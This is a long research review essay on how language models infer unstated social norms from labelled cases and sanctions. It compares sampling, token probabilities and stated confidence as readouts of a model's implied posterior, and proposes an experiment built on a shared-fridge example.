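The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm. At each step, the model receives a picture of the room and a written list of positions. It replies with its reasoning, an action, its best hypothesis about the norm, and a confidence between 0 and 1. At least one of the other agents ignores the norm, so the model can observe violations.

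Li and colleagues then copy the model's last hypothesis into the prompts for six test runs, three in the same café and three in an unfamiliar room. In every run, the shortest route to the goals breaks the norm. A run is a joint success if the newcomer reaches both goals without a violation. The table gives the rates for the café:

| | All norms | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
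| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 36.1% | 0% | 37.5% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 100% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88% | 100% | 100% | 88% | 67% |

Four smaller open-weight models scored at most 3.3%. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm more than doubled its joint success, so most of its failures came from not knowing the norm. In unfamiliar rooms, Claude Opus 5 reached 51.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 40.7%. Each model had one learning run per norm, which gives these rates a standard error of up to about 7 percentage points. The difference between the top two models could therefore be due to chance.

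The human figure of 88% is based on the best result for each norm rather than the average, because Li and colleagues wanted to check that people can solve the tasks. Fifty people each tried two norms from a set of 25, so about four people tried each norm. If each person had an even chance of learning a norm, at least one of the four would learn it 94% of the time. The 88% therefore doesn't show that an ordinary person does better than Claude Opus 5.

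### How the written beliefs changed

Li and colleagues tracked the hypotheses over time by having GPT-5.6 Sol score each one from 1 to 7 against the true norm. For the stronger models, the scores rose quickly in the first 50 steps and then levelled off below the maximum, although the models kept receiving penalties. Thirty people reviewed a sample of the scores and agreed with 70% of them, but they saw GPT-5.6 Sol's score and reasons before answering, which may have influenced them.

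The hypotheses improved most after the model's own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after other agents' permitted moves. Li and colleagues conclude that models make poor use of what happens to others. But a Bayesian learner would show some of the same pattern, because a model that tries to obey its current hypothesis is penalized mainly when that hypothesis is wrong, whereas most permitted moves fit nearly every candidate norm. In the fridge example after case 3, another case of labelled food taken after asking raises the consent norm's weight only from 0.88 to 0.97 if it is marked "permitted", but lowers it to 0.47 if it is marked "violation".

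The prompt also makes the newcomer's own penalties easier to use. It describes them in words, keeps them in a log of the last ten steps, and retains up to five older ones. Other agents' penalties appear only as red crosses in the picture of the current step, so the model can remember them only if it wrote about them in its reasoning. Some of the difference may therefore come from how well the model remembers penalties or reads the picture, rather than from inference.

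One run gives clearer evidence of a failure. At step 40, GPT-5.6 Sol's hypothesis was that agents must not move within a distance of 6 of anyone from another group. It kept this hypothesis until step 96, even though other agents made 173 such moves in that time without a penalty, and revised it only after receiving a penalty itself. In the fridge example, the equivalent would be a newcomer who still believes in the ownership norm after watching colleagues take each other's food after asking, 173 times, without an objection.

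NormGym penalises every violation immediately, so a Bayesian learner that knew this would reject the hypothesis after the first unpunished move. Suppose instead that the learner notices each penalty only with probability $d$. After $k$ unpunished moves, the odds of the hypothesis against a rival norm that permits the moves are

$$\text{odds after } k \text{ moves} = (1-d)^k \times \text{odds before}$$

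If the learner notices only one penalty in ten and starts 99% sure of its hypothesis, the rival norm becomes more likely after 44 moves. After 173 moves, the odds against the hypothesis are more than 800,000 to one. The hypothesis would still be more likely at that point only if the learner missed about 97% of penalties.

This calculation assumes that the learner misses penalties independently. If GPT-5.6 Sol could not make out the crosses at all, their absence was not evidence, and keeping the hypothesis was less unreasonable. A version of the test that lists every agent's penalties in text would show whether reading the picture was the problem. Without that version, the run shows that the system of picture, prompt and model failed to use the evidence, but not where it failed.

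### The unused confidence scores

NormGym comes close to recording stated confidence during norm learning. With seven models, 50 norms and 200 steps per norm, it had 70,000 opportunities to record a hypothesis and the model's confidence in it. But Li and colleagues don't analyse the confidence scores in the main text or the appendices. The judge ignored the scores, which were used only in the model's own later prompts. Those prompts repeated its latest hypothesis and confidence during both the learning steps and the test runs. Nobody has reported whether GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence fell during the 173 moves, or whether confidence kept rising after the hypotheses stopped improving.

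Even a full analysis would give the weight of only one norm at each step. It would also need a reference posterior, which Li and colleagues don't compute. NormGym has most of what is needed to compute one, because each of its 50 norms has an exact formal definition and the penalties contain no errors. If all the norms start with equal weight, the posterior is split equally among the norms that fit every observed move and penalty. Norm entropy starts at 5.64 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 50, and falls to zero when only one norm is left.

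Such a posterior would also help explain why the hypotheses stop improving after 50 steps. For example, one norm forbids the left door and another requires everyone to use the right door. Only an exit through the bottom door can distinguish them. If nobody used that door, a correct learner would remain split between the two norms, and a confidence above 0.5 in either would be too high. Li and colleagues argue that continued violations kept supplying evidence, but a second penalty for using the same door would add no new evidence.

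The written hypotheses are also hard to match to a list of norms. When Li and colleagues split the final hypotheses into separate rules, 43% of Claude Opus 5's rules were unsupported additions, and 29% repeated general instructions about the task. In one run the model correctly described a queue that bends left, but added an exit route and areas to keep out of. These extra rules may partly reflect caution. The penalty is 20 points for a violation and 0.1 for a step, so avoiding an area that has a 5% chance of being forbidden is worth a detour of up to ten steps. A model might therefore write "keep out" even if it thinks the area is probably permitted.

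In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL 4B, to choose the true norm from a lettered list after seeing a record of the events. Its accuracy on norms outside the training set rose from 17% to 47%, but its joint success in the full task rose only from 0% to 3.9%. Training the model both to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' moves brought joint success to 13.7%. The model's hypotheses still barely changed after it observed other agents. Li and colleagues scored only the letter the model chose, though the lettered list was well suited to measuring the token probability of each letter.

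### Sanctions without an explanation

In NormGym, a red cross shows which move broke the norm. The sanction in *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) is vaguer. A newcomer, Gemma 3 4B, answers difficult multiple-choice questions and can discuss them with two other models. Those models share their reasoning if the newcomer's messages follow a hidden norm, and otherwise reply "No response." The 48 norms are arbitrary requirements for the text, such as including a check mark, using "true" exactly twice, or replacing "and" with the invented word "drendal".

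A refusal of this kind carries little information. A message that breaks all 48 norms would get the same refusal whichever norm was in force, so the refusal would not change a Bayesian learner's weights. The other models' messages are more useful because they all follow the norm.

The newcomer had only a record of the last ten debates to learn from and mostly failed to follow the norm, even in a version that used Claude Sonnet. Wynn and colleagues then added an editor, a second model that rewrites the newcomer's messages to fit the norm. This helped considerably, but the editor's prompt directs it towards the community's norms, so some of the improvement may come from that instruction.

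The simplest editor, which imitates the other models' messages without stating a rule, had the best average, following the norm 61% of the time. Another editor, which writes down the rule before applying it, followed the norm 63% of the time with Gemma 4 31B, but only 12% with GPT-5 Nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B. A model can therefore follow a norm without stating it, and asking a weaker model to state the norm may make it do worse.

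Some results depended on details that should not affect the inference. When Qwen3 8B edited by imitation, it followed the norm "begin with gramblix" 62% of the time but "begin with zorbax" only 2% of the time. A Bayesian learner with equal priors would learn both norms equally fast from equivalent examples. The model may have inferred both norms but had trouble producing one of the words. For this reason, the model's verdict on a probe case is a cleaner measure of what it inferred than its compliance.

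Wynn and colleagues also gave the other models personal habits that nobody enforced. The editors copied these too, and those that followed the norm best copied the most habits. In one example, the norm required a single symbol, but the editor wrote that it also required a second symbol and two particular words.

Copying everything can be sensible for a newcomer that doesn't know which feature matters. A message with all four features gets a reply whichever of them is the norm, so the reply doesn't show which one it is. To find out, the newcomer would have to leave out one feature at a time. Case 3 similarly separates the consent norm from the ownership norm by having someone ask first. The written description is harder to justify, because it presents all four features as requirements.

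Copying the other models' habits was no longer the safe choice when Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and gave those models habits that used up many of the words, such as opening with a sonnet. With Gemma 4 31B as the editor, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues contrast this with studies of children, who copy pointless actions less often when copying has drawbacks.

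Stronger models may be better at ignoring such habits. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still had perfect joint success on six of the norms. On one of the other two, it interpreted the pauses as rules about queueing and right of way and missed the actual rule about a door. This was an easy test, because the norms were chosen from those the model had already mastered.

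### Hidden rules and average human answers

Experiments on other hidden rules resemble the fridge example more closely, because they give explicit labels. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) adapts a task that Piantadosi and colleagues gave to people in 2016. The learner sees a set of a few objects that differ in size, colour and shape, and has to decide which are "wudsy". After each set, the learner is shown the right answers. The rule may be simple ("blue"), combine features ("blue or small, but not both") or compare objects ("the only medium-sized object in its set").

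The best earlier account of people's answers was a Bayesian learner that builds candidate rules from logical parts such as "and", "or" and "not". Loo and colleagues report that language models fit people's answers at least as well. The Debrief, a news site, quotes them as saying that a further-trained version of Gemma 7B often improved and faltered at the same points as people. They suggest that it may use a similar inference procedure. But they found that the models' predictions about which rules people infer differed qualitatively from the Bayesian learner's, so they think the models are unlikely to merely implement that learner.

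A model that closely matches average human answers may not match individual people's posteriors, because averaging hides how each person divides probability among the norms. Suppose that after case 2, 48 people in 100 are certain of the ownership norm and 52 are certain of the consent norm. When the next case is unlabelled food taken after asking, 48% of them answer "violation". A model that gives "violation" a probability of 0.48 matches the group average, even though everyone in the group is certain.

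Averaging people's answers also distorts how much they appear to update. Suppose two equally large groups consider only the ownership and consent norms. One starts at odds of 9:1 for ownership and the other at 9:1 for consent, so the average weight on consent is 0.5. Case 3 multiplies everyone's odds for consent by nine. The first group's weight on consent rises to 0.5 and the second's to 0.99, for an average of 0.74. A single Bayesian learner that started at 0.5 would reach 0.90. A language model that matched the average human answer exactly would seem to update too little, multiplying the odds by about three, even though each person had updated correctly.

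Other studies find a worse match between language models and people. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) compared the two on the Number Game. A Bayesian model captured people's answers better than the language models did. People could generalise from a single example and used both mathematical rules and similarity between numbers. The language models needed more examples and relied more on mathematical rules.

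*On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (2025) tested the size principle with examples such as 93, 43, 83 and 53, which are all odd and all end in 3. Of the numbers up to 100, 50 are odd and 10 end in 3, so if the four examples were drawn at random, they favour the narrower rule by a factor of 625. People and a Bayesian model strongly favoured that rule, but GPT-4o did so only when the prompt included information about the possible rules. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the result suggests that listing the candidate norms to measure a model's uncertainty may also change its inference.

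### Learners that keep one hypothesis at a time

A learner can approximate Bayes' rule without weighing several rules at once. *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which 100 children aged seven to ten had five minutes to open five boxes with 13 keys. Each box opened with the key whose number matched the number of shapes on the box. The experimenters had misleadingly suggested matching colours, and even the right key sometimes failed. Two thirds of the children opened every box, but only 15% then applied the number rule to a new box.

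The model that best fitted the children's behavior tracks a small set of rules, sometimes adds new ones, and assumes that keys are unreliable. If a rule predicts that a key will work, the key works with probability $\rho$. With $\rho = 0.7$, one failure multiplies the rule's weight by 0.3 instead of eliminating the rule. Versions that assumed reliable keys, or that never added new rules, fitted less well.

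Qin and colleagues also had language models write and revise the rules as short programs. They used these programs to study what form a hypothesis might take, and don't present them as a model of children's thinking. GPT-5.2 could complete the task with just one rule at a time. Qin and colleagues compare this to a strategy called win-stay, lose-sample, in which a learner keeps a rule while it works and draws another when it fails.

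Some versions of this strategy give exactly the Bayesian posterior across many runs. Suppose a learner holds norm $n$ with probability $w_n$. After a verdict that has likelihood $L_n$ under that norm, it keeps the norm with probability $L_n$ and otherwise draws a new one from the updated posterior $p$. Let $Z$ be the sum of $w_n L_n$ over all norms. Bayes' rule gives $w_n L_n = Z p_n$, so the probability of ending with norm $n$ is

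$$w_n L_n + (1-Z)\,p_n = Z p_n + (1-Z)\,p_n = p_n$$

After case 3, 88% of such learners would hold the consent norm, matching the reference posterior, but each would hold only one norm. Sampling many runs would recover the posterior, whereas asking one run for its confidence might not if the learner reported certainty in its current norm. The learner still needs some way to draw from the posterior, so this strategy doesn't completely replace weighing norms.

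GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour during the 173 moves resembles a version of this strategy that counts only the model's own penalties as failures. One published run isn't enough to show that the model generally learns this way.

### A test with all three readouts

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have applied sampling, token probabilities and stated confidence to the same candidate norms after the same few labelled cases. The fridge example contains most of what such an experiment would need.

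Each prompt would describe the four candidate norms (ownership, label, consent and open fridge) and give zero to four labelled cases. It would state that the norms are equally likely, that each verdict has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, and that the experimenter chose the actions without looking at the verdicts. This last condition means the size principle does not apply. A second version would leave out these statements to test whether the model updates sensibly without being given the numbers.

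The experimenter should also test an invented version of the scenario. For example, villagers might object to someone picking up any stone, only striped stones, only stones the person hasn't tapped first, or no stones. The reference posterior stays the same, but the training text gives the model little reason to prefer one norm. If the model matches the reference posterior for stones but not for food, its prior about shared fridges is a likely cause.

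The choice of cases matters more than their number. One sequence would be cases 1 to 3, followed by the contradictory fourth case. Another would have the same verdicts in the same order, but point to a different norm:

1. Someone takes labelled food without asking. Verdict: violation.
2. Someone takes labelled food after asking. Verdict: violation.
3. Someone takes unlabelled food without asking. Verdict: permitted.

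Here the label norm ends with a weight of 0.88. A model that only counted verdicts would give the same answer for both sequences. The experimenter should also include cases that barely change the reference posterior, such as a repeat of case 1 after case 2, to catch a model that becomes more confident whenever the prompt gets longer.

After each case, the experimenter would apply the readouts in separate conversations:

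- For sampling, the model names the norm in its own words in 200 conversations at temperature 1, and the experimenter groups the answers by their verdicts on the four kinds of action.
- For token probabilities, the experimenter reads the probability of "violation" for all four kinds of action, and the probabilities of four letters that stand for the norms, with the options in every rotation.
- For stated confidence, the model divides 100% among the four norms and "some other norm".

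The token-probability readout requires an open-weight model. The experimenter should run every readout without reasoning, then repeat the sampling and stated-confidence readouts with reasoning. Otherwise a difference between readouts could be due to reasoning instead of the readout method. Testing several wordings of each prompt and several orders of the cases would show how much the results vary for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

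A free-text answer may contain a norm that isn't on the list. Filbry and colleagues let the model add animals during 20 Questions, and note that this departs from strict Bayesian updating, because a hypothesis missing from the initial list has a prior of zero. An experimenter could instead give the new norm a prior and recalculate the posterior starting with the first case. The experimenter could get the new norm's likelihoods by translating it into code, as Ellis did for number rules and as the agent in *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) does for rules about scenes.

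There would be two reference posteriors, one from the stated prior and error rate and one from the model's own prior and likelihoods. The sequence with the contradictory fourth case separates several kinds of learner. The table gives the weight of the consent norm for each:

| Learner | After case 2 | After case 3 | After case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Changes the log odds half as much as it should | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
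| Uses only the latest case | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Ignores the contradictory case | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Reports only its best guess | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 |

Close agreement between all three readouts and the first row would be the best support for Bayesian updating. In both scenarios, case 3 should multiply the odds of consent against ownership by about nine, and case 4 should reverse the change. Norm entropy should rise from 0.63 to 1.29 bits after case 4, an increase several times the random error with 200 samples. Reordering the cases should make little difference.

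A factor near three in every readout would be evidence that the model consistently underreacts. It would be strong evidence against Bayesian updating if entropy fell after the contradictory case, or if the model gave the same answer to both sequences of two violations and one permission. If the readouts moved in opposite directions after the same case, no single set of weights could account for all the outputs.

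Other results would be harder to interpret. If a model matched the reference posterior only when it reasoned and the prompt stated the prior and the error rate, it would be unclear, as with ProteinWorld, whether it updates correctly when it has to supply those numbers itself. A model might also name the consent norm in all 200 samples after case 3 but state a confidence of 88% in it. It may be updating correctly and giving its best guess when asked for one norm. The verdict probabilities for the four kinds of action could support this explanation if they implied a weight near 0.88 on the consent norm.

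## Why the methods disagree and which one predicts behaviour

Readouts can differ even if nothing is wrong with the model, because they ask different questions and one posterior gives each question its own correct answer. After the three fridge cases, a learner with the reference posterior would answer like this:

| Request | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Name a norm, drawn in proportion to its weight | consent in 88% of conversations |
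| Name the likeliest norm | consent in 100% of conversations |
| Give the probability of the consent norm | 88% |
| Give the probability of "violation" for unlabelled food taken after asking | 18% |
| Give the likeliest verdict on that action | "permitted" in 100% of conversations |

The same weights produce the 88%, 100% and 18%, so these figures do not represent three degrees of certainty. Even ratings of "the norm you named" can correctly differ between conversations. A learner that names norms in proportion to their weights should state 88% after naming the consent norm and 10% after naming the ownership norm, and its ratings should average about 78% over many conversations.

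An experimenter has to convert every answer into weights over the norms before comparing readouts. Two readouts really disagree if their weights still differ after allowing for temperature, sampling error and competition between wordings. Such a disagreement can have several causes, and more than one may affect the same model.

### Sharpening by instruction tuning

Instruction tuning rewards good answers, and most requests need only one. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested requests that need varied answers. They told GPT-4o to output A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, one letter per conversation. It output A in all 200 conversations. When they swapped the probabilities, it switched to B, so the numbers did affect its choice. When asked to describe the distribution in a single reply, it gave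 0.70 and 0.30.

They measured errors by total variation distance, which is 0 for a perfect match and at most 1:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

Over five such tasks, eight prompts that asked for one sample per conversation had average distances of 0.43 to 0.52, even when they asked for step-by-step reasoning. Two prompts that asked for a description of the distribution had an average distance of 0.03. This contrast overstates the advantage of descriptions, because the prompt contained the distribution and the model only had to repeat it.

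Survey questions are a better test because the prompt does not supply the distribution of answers. When GPT-4o answered 100 questions as 100 respondents with realistic demographic profiles, its pooled answers were at a distance of 0.46 from those of real Americans. Its direct estimate of the distribution was closer, at 0.22.

Jang and colleagues then compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions:

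| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

For OLMo 2, whose developers released every stage of training, the distance rose at each stage after the base model, from 0.24 to 0.44. More training alone doesn't have this effect, since a version of Qwen trained on trillions of extra tokens of ordinary text and code had a distance of only 0.17. Jang and colleagues also gradually added the instruction-tuning update to Qwen's base weights while keeping the prompt the same. The distance rose from 0.20 with none of the update to 0.46 with all of it, and to 0.52 with 125% of it. Because only the weights changed, this is strong evidence that tuning contributes to the problem in these small models. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) likewise found that instruction tuning lowers the entropy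 of a model's text, although the effect grew with model size in only some families.

Lowering the temperature leaves two equally probable answers equally probable, but sharpening can favour one of them. When the target gave the numbers 1 and 5 a probability of 0.5 each, GPT-4o chose 1 every time, perhaps because a slight preference settled the tie. Similarly, a model might name the ownership norm in every sample after case 2 of the fridge example, then the consent norm in every sample after case 3. Estimated from the counts, the probability of the consent norm would jump from 0 to 1, although the posterior had moved from 0.47 to 0.88.

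Raising the temperature would not necessarily help. For some targets, the scores of GPT-4o's top two answers differed by more than 14, which makes the first over a million times as probable as the second. Recovering a 70/30 split from that gap would take a temperature near 17, and the service allows at most 2.

The tie after case 2 is also the best place to test for sharpening. A model that always names the consent norm is 0.53 from the reference posterior at that point, above the 0.20 threshold that Jang and colleagues use for failure. After case 3 its distance is 0.12, so the same behaviour would pass. If an open-weight model's samples divide fairly evenly between the two norms before tuning, and become more lopsided as the experimenter adds the tuning update to the weights and keeps the prompt the same, sharpening is the likely cause.

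### Wording and protocol

The probability of an answer depends on the text before it, so token probabilities may disagree with stated confidence because of where the experimenter reads them. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, isolated this effect with Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Ministral 3 8B. Each model answered questions from four datasets, for 20 model-dataset combinations, and stated the probability that each answer was correct. Kim and Kang then computed the average token probability of the same answer after three different texts, keeping the stated probability and the grade fixed.

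| Text before the answer | Average token probability | Chance that a right answer scores above a wrong one | Average gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:" | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| The question, with "Answer:" moved to the start of the reply | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| The original prompt, which asks for a guess and its probability | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
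| Stated confidence, for comparison | – | 0.70 | 0.43 |

The average gap is about the same after both prompts, but token probabilities were mostly too low after the bare question and too high in all 20 combinations after the original prompt. Switching prompts changed the difference in calibration between the two readouts by 0.29 on average, which is nearly as large as the average difference itself (0.30). In eight combinations, the switch reversed which readout was better calibrated. Four larger models, including Qwen 2.5 72B, showed the effect at least as strongly.

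Most of the improvement in ranking came from the instruction. Asking for the shortest possible guess, without mentioning probability, raised the chance that a right answer scored above a wrong one from 0.55 to 0.72. One likely reason is that without this instruction, a model often starts a full sentence, so a short answer has a low probability whether or not it is right. An experimenter who scores "never take another's food without asking" after a bare question about the fridge could get a low probability for the same reason.

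Answers seem less sensitive when the models choose from lettered options. The change was small for every model except Qwen 3.5 9B, but this test was easier because even the plainest prompt asked for only a letter.

Stated confidence also depends on how an answer is worded. Kim and Kang asked models to rate supplied answers and found that the usual form of a correct answer got 0.11 more confidence than another accepted form, while a correct answer got only 0.06 more than a plausible wrong one. A model might therefore give the consent norm different weights depending on whether the list says "never take another's food without asking" or "ask before you take someone's food".

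The program that scores the replies can add errors. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* tested a program that took the first character of each reply as the chosen letter. When the prompt asked for reasoning, average accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 0.80 to 0.14, because replies began with words such as "The" or "Looking". Searching the same replies for a final answer raised accuracy to 0.76. In a fridge experiment, the first-character program would count "Bystanders object only when nobody asks" as choosing option B.

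To test for a protocol effect, the experimenter can keep the model and the labelled cases fixed and change only the prompt or the scoring. A disagreement that reverses under these changes is evidence about the measurement and only weak evidence about the norms. Kim and Kang recommend reading token probabilities in the context where the score will be used. For norms, that means a prompt like the one in which the model will judge or choose actions.

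### Reasoning that settles on one norm

A model that writes out its reasoning often commits to an answer long before it states one. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) measured confidence in the final answer after each step of the reasoning. In most of the reasoning texts, a single sentence took the model from no clear answer to its final one. For gpt-oss-20b on mathematics problems, confidence was usually close to either its level without reasoning or its final level. Gemma 4 26B often settled on its answer after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

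Such a jump can be correct in mathematics, where one step of a calculation may settle the answer. But three cases about a fridge leave the ownership norm with a weight of 0.10, so a model that becomes nearly certain by the end of its reasoning has dropped an alternative that the evidence still supports.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found a related problem in models that answer questions about images. Reasoning usually improved their accuracy but made the token probabilities of their answers worse at separating right from wrong. Text length doesn't explain this, since longer texts were associated with lower confidence on average.

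The experimenter can interrupt the reasoning at several points and ask for the answer letter immediately. If the probabilities in each run jump after one sentence, and different runs jump to different norms, the model's uncertainty comes mainly from variation in the reasoning it writes. Averaging the final probabilities over many runs should then remove their disagreement with the sampled answers. Averaging would not remove a disagreement caused by sharpening, because a sharpened model would settle on the same norm in nearly every run.

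### Confidence as a manner of speaking

The number a model states may also reflect a learned style of communication instead of what the model has inferred, as *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) warns. People who sound sure often write 90% or 95%, and a model can learn to do the same.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* compared stated confidence and token probability on the same questions. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult test with ten options per question, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi-4 mini, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B got between 16% and 29% right. Each model's average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above its average token probability and 60 to 78 points above its accuracy. Stated confidence was still higher than token probability and accuracy in every model when the prompt asked for a percentage instead of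 a decimal.

On easier tests, neither readout was consistently better calibrated. The large differences appeared when the models spread their token probabilities over several options but still stated high confidence. A model given a few labelled cases that fit several norms could do the same. The models tested were small, so the result may not hold for the largest ones.

The certainty a model expresses depends heavily on the format of the rating. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) used scenarios that called for expressing uncertainty. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it used words, in 27% when it could decline to answer, and in 80% when it gave a number up to 5. If its uncertainty was the same in all three formats, most of the false certainty in the numerical ratings came from the format.

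Experiments on models' internal activations suggest how this can happen. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identified components that raise a model's stated confidence in the answer it has committed to, largely regardless of whether that answer is correct. Cacioli cites a study by Miao and Ungar in which the internal signals for calibration and for stated confidence pointed in unrelated directions. He concludes that the model contains useful information that its stated number doesn't reflect.

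Stated confidence is partly habit, but *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that models also compute a confidence signal while answering and retrieve it when someone asks for a number. This signal was not just a copy of the token probabilities, so a stated 95% may carry some information about the norm even if the number is far too high.

The contradictory fourth fridge case would help to separate habit from sharpening. It should bring the probability of the consent norm back down from 0.88 to 0.47. If the verdict probabilities reflect this drop but the stated confidence stays near 95%, that figure is probably a habit. If the stated distribution reflects the drop but the model still names the consent norm in every sample, sharpening is the better explanation.

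### No single stored distribution

The readouts might also disagree because the model has no single set of weights over the candidate norms for them all to measure. Filbry and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for incoherent probabilities across conversations. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a simpler state, a secret choice, persists.

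One model received ten numbers or ten named things and chose one without revealing it. Another model then asked yes-or-no questions to identify the choice. After each answer, Luo and colleagues copied the conversation into a separate branch and asked the first model which item it had chosen. The branch did not affect the main game. The table gives the share of turns at which the reported choice changed:

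| Model | Numbers | Numbers, with reasoning | Named things | Named things, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | – | 23% | – |
| Seed 1.6 | 17% | 29% | 11% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 38% | 54% | 38% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 71% | 12% | 33% |

Nearly every game included at least one change. Luo and colleagues set the temperature to zero for the versions without reasoning, so random sampling doesn't explain those results. It may have added to the changes in some of the reasoning versions, where the provider did not allow a temperature of zero.

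They also trained Qwen 2.5 14B to keep its distribution over the ten numbers close to where it started. The share of turns with a change fell from 37% to 14%, but the model's answers still contradicted each other in every game. Making the reported choice more stable therefore didn't make the answers consistent with it.

These results count against the idea that the models, none of them recent, fix a choice internally and consult it later. They are weaker evidence against an implied posterior, because a learner with stable weights over norms can still name different norms on different occasions. For example, two independent draws from the reference posterior after case 3 would differ about 21% of the time. Weights that changed when the labelled cases did not, for instance after a few questions about the weather, would be stronger evidence against an implied posterior.

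An implied posterior can be useful even if the model stores nothing like it. Economists describe people's choices with probabilities and preferences without claiming that anyone has those numbers in their head. Such a description is useful if it predicts choices that were not used to build it. In the fridge example, an experimenter could estimate the weights on the candidate norms from the model's stated confidence and then predict the four verdict probabilities, or estimate them from the verdicts and then predict what the model does with a colleague's yoghurt.

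This prediction also lets the experimenter test whether "the model's posterior" is a useful description. If each readout is fitted well by its own set of weights, but those sets all differ even after controlling for tuning, prompts and reasoning, then the description is not useful. The experimenter would have to report separate weights for naming norms, judging actions and rating confidence.

### Which readout predicts choices

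Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether a model's stated probabilities explain its decisions. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout details of patients who might have heart disease, diabetes, or one of the causes of fever or crying in children. The model stated the probability of the condition in one conversation, and in another it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred. They ran GPT-5 with both minimal and high reasoning effort, which gave 16 combinations of model and task.

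If the stated probability captures everything relevant that the model has inferred, its decision should reveal nothing more about whether the patient is ill. In symbols, with $a$ for the decision, $\theta$ for the patient's true condition and $p$ for the stated probability:

$$a \perp \theta \mid p$$

All 16 combinations failed this test. Among patients with the same stated probability, the model's decisions still carried some information about who was ill, though usually not much. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

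Decisions should also shift towards a positive diagnosis as the stated probability rises. Nine combinations clearly met this condition, six were consistent with a weaker version of it, and Llama 4 Scout violated it on fever. Yamin and colleagues also broke the models' probabilities down by a further fact about the patient. The probabilities were often incoherent, and the models that did well on decisions didn't always do well on this test. An experimenter therefore has to test separately whether a model's probabilities obey Bayes' rule and whether they predict its decisions.

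The same test could use simulated offices with different norms. The experimenter would compare only offices where the model states the same distribution over the four norms. If the model refuses a colleague's offered food more often in the offices that actually have the ownership norm, its choices depend on information missing from its stated distribution.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) suggests that a model's decision to answer a question may likewise depend on an internal probability that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

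*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* compared how well stated confidence and token probability predict whether a model will abstain from answering. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B first answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The experimenters read the token probability of each answer and, in a separate step, had the model rate its confidence in that answer on the ten-phrase scale. They then asked the same questions again with a fifth option, to abstain.

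GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. A 0.1 increase in its token probability, after correction for overconfidence, lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. Stated confidence was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, but in all four models, using both measures predicted abstention better than using either alone. The correlation between the two was only 0.3 to 0.4.

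To test for a causal effect, the experimenters changed Gemma's activations. They subtracted its average activations on low-confidence questions from those on high-confidence questions, then added or subtracted the difference while it answered new questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when pushed hardest towards low confidence and 7.0% when pushed hardest towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 59% to 54%.

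This shows that the signal affects the choice, but the signal may not measure only confidence. The experimenters defined confidence here as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining, so the added activations may partly encode the decision to abstain. In Gemma, the activations just before the answer also predicted both readouts, and neither readout added much to what those activations explained. Stated confidence and token probability may therefore be two incomplete summaries of the same internal state.

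The better measure depends on what is being predicted. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* found that token probabilities, once calibrated, were more closely related than stated confidence to whether an answer was right. Stated confidence is the more natural predictor of whether a model will stand by a norm it has named, while token probabilities are the more natural predictor of whether the norm is correct. Nobody has tested either claim on norms learned from labelled cases.

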